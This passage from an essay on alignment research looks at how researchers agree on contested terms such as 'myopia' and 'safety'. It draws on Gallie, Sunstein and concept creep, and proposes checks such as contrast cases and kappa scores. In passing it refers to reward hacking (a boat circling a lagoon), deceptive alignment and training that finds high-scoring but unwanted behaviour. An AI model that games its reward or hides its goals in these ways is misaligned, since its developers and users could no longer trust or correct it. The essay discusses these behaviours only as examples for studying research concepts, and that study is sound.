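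Gallie admitted that these conditions could also fit a word whose users merely confuse two concepts. To exclude such cases, he required that the rivals all accept the authority of an original exemplar and that their competition plausibly helps to develop what the exemplar achieved. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes the exemplar as a common ancestor that each side claims to represent truly.

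On this account, agreement about an example is poor evidence of agreement about the concept, because the people who accept the example interpret it differently. Gallie also noted that a person who uses such a concept properly once may next use it in a different way that is just as proper.

Myopia probably isn't essentially contested. Calling something myopic doesn't in itself express approval, and Gallie suspected that purely descriptive concepts never meet his other conditions. Hubinger also told a critic that they were welcome to call an HCH imitator non-myopic, since that wasn't the version of myopia he cared about. Someone defending their view of democracy would be unlikely to concede the word so easily. "Safety" is a better candidate, because people on every side want their own work to count as safety research.

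### Agreement without a theory

People can often work together without sharing a theory. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that participants in legal disputes try to agree on particular outcomes, and on relatively narrow reasons for them, without agreeing on fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges might agree that an employer who broke a written promise to a worker must compensate the worker, even if one judge cares about fairness and the other about economic efficiency. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show one another respect.

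AI researchers benefit from agreements of this kind. People could agree that the boat circling in the lagoon had gone wrong, and developers could fix the reward, without a theory of reward hacking. There is still no definition that everyone accepts, so waiting for one would have held up repairs.

Sunstein's argument supports triangulation by examples less strongly than it first seems to. The people he describes agree on a narrow reason as well as a verdict, while a bare list of examples gives only verdicts. Courts also have judges to decide the next case if lawyers disagree about it. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, and they want to know in advance how their concepts apply to systems that don't exist yet.

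In law, the next case can arise for all sorts of reasons, whereas training searches for whatever earns a high score. If Ruth writes the training objective and Sam relies on the result, training may produce the very forecaster they disagree about. Shared verdicts are therefore a reasonable basis for fixing a known failure, but a weak one for guaranteeing that a new system is safe.

### How "safety" broadened

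Even settled agreement about cases may not last. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts. A concept can creep vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of case.

In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The term later spread vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted an equal, and horizontally to adults in workplaces, shunning and online intimidation.

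Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has changed from its older definition in safety science. Engineers who used that definition traditionally focused on direct harms such as burns, broken bones and trauma. They also considered less obvious causes of accidents, such as a cockpit display so crowded that the pilot reacts too slowly.

The vertical creep extends to milder effects on mental health. Some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to include users' emotional wellbeing. One horizontal extension is to injustice built into social systems. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The other horizontal extension is to existential risk, including the fear that people will lose control of their future.

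Fearnley and Habli support this history with quotations and policy documents, but they do not measure how often people used the word in each sense. The result also depends on where the history starts. Many researchers who worry about existential risk did not come from safety engineering, so part of the apparent broadening may be two communities using the same word differently. Extinction involves death, which was always a central harm in safety science, so Fearnley and Habli's case for calling existential risk a new kind of harm is stronger for the loss of human agency than for extinction.

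They do not say whether the broadening is good or bad overall. The broadening encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and to state which harms their safety arguments cover. It has also divided the field. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the concept now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and protect people from layoffs. Gallie required that competition between rival uses help develop the original achievement, and these arguments make it doubtful that "safety" meets that condition.

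A fixed list of cases would probably have slowed the vertical creep, but only if it included contrast cases. If the list had contained only positive cases, such as a machine that causes a brain injury and an accident that causes lasting trauma, someone could have added severe anxiety because it resembles trauma, then mild anxiety because it resembles severe anxiety, and eventually a bad mood. Each step looks small and is consistent with the list. If the list had also included a program that merely annoys its users, marked as not unsafe, people would at some point have had to overturn an agreed verdict to continue.

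The list would have done less to stop the horizontal creep. Engineers in the 1970s could not have decided whether to include chatbots or faked videos, because they had no reason to think of them. A definition might not have stopped it either, since the definition of "bullying" began with three fairly clear conditions and people dropped them one by one.

Slowing the change isn't always desirable. The old boundary partly reflected what older machines could do, and anyone who shares Harding and Kirk-Giannini's aim of reducing harm from AI would not want to keep it for its own sake. A list marked with its date would still be useful, because later readers could see which verdicts had changed and ask why. Fearnley and Habli similarly conclude that researchers and policymakers should be explicit about what they mean by safety.

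### Checks for a working list

Researchers who want to keep working from examples can easily check whether they agree. The first check is to add contrast cases, ideally ones that separate the interpretations people actually have. To find such cases, each person writes a sentence saying what they think the examples share, and the group then tries to invent a system that fits one sentence but not another. Ruth and Sam would have found their forecaster quickly this way, because "later rewards" and "side effects" are clearly different.

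People should also judge new cases separately, each writing down a verdict and a reason before any discussion. Otherwise they tend to adapt to one another, the way Dai grew used to Hubinger's meaning of "act-based corrigibility". Recording the reasons matters because two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

Raw agreement can be flattering. Suppose two people judge ten cases. One calls five of them myopic, the other calls six of them myopic, and they agree on seven. They would agree on half by chance, so their kappa is

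(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

The two AI judges in *BAITBENCH* reached an agreement score of 0.872 on reward hacking. A score from only ten cases is very rough, and the group will learn more from the three cases that caused disagreement than from the score.

Once the members' verdicts differ, the group needs to state what the concept is for. A newspaper that doesn't want its forecasts to steer its readers needs Sam's reading. Developers who worry about deceptive alignment need a reading closer to Ruth's. If the group's members share a purpose, they can choose the reading that serves it and correct the list.

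If Ruth and Sam have different purposes, they should split the term. Ruth's reading is close to what *Non-myopia stories* calls episodic myopia, and Sam's is close to what it calls consequence-blindness, so those names would be suitable. A group that splits a term after every disagreement will end up with a separate word for each case, so a split is worthwhile only when the difference would change what someone builds or tests. "Myopia" can remain the name of the research topic while Demski and others work out what belongs in it. But anyone who claims that a system is safe because it is myopic should use one of the narrower terms.
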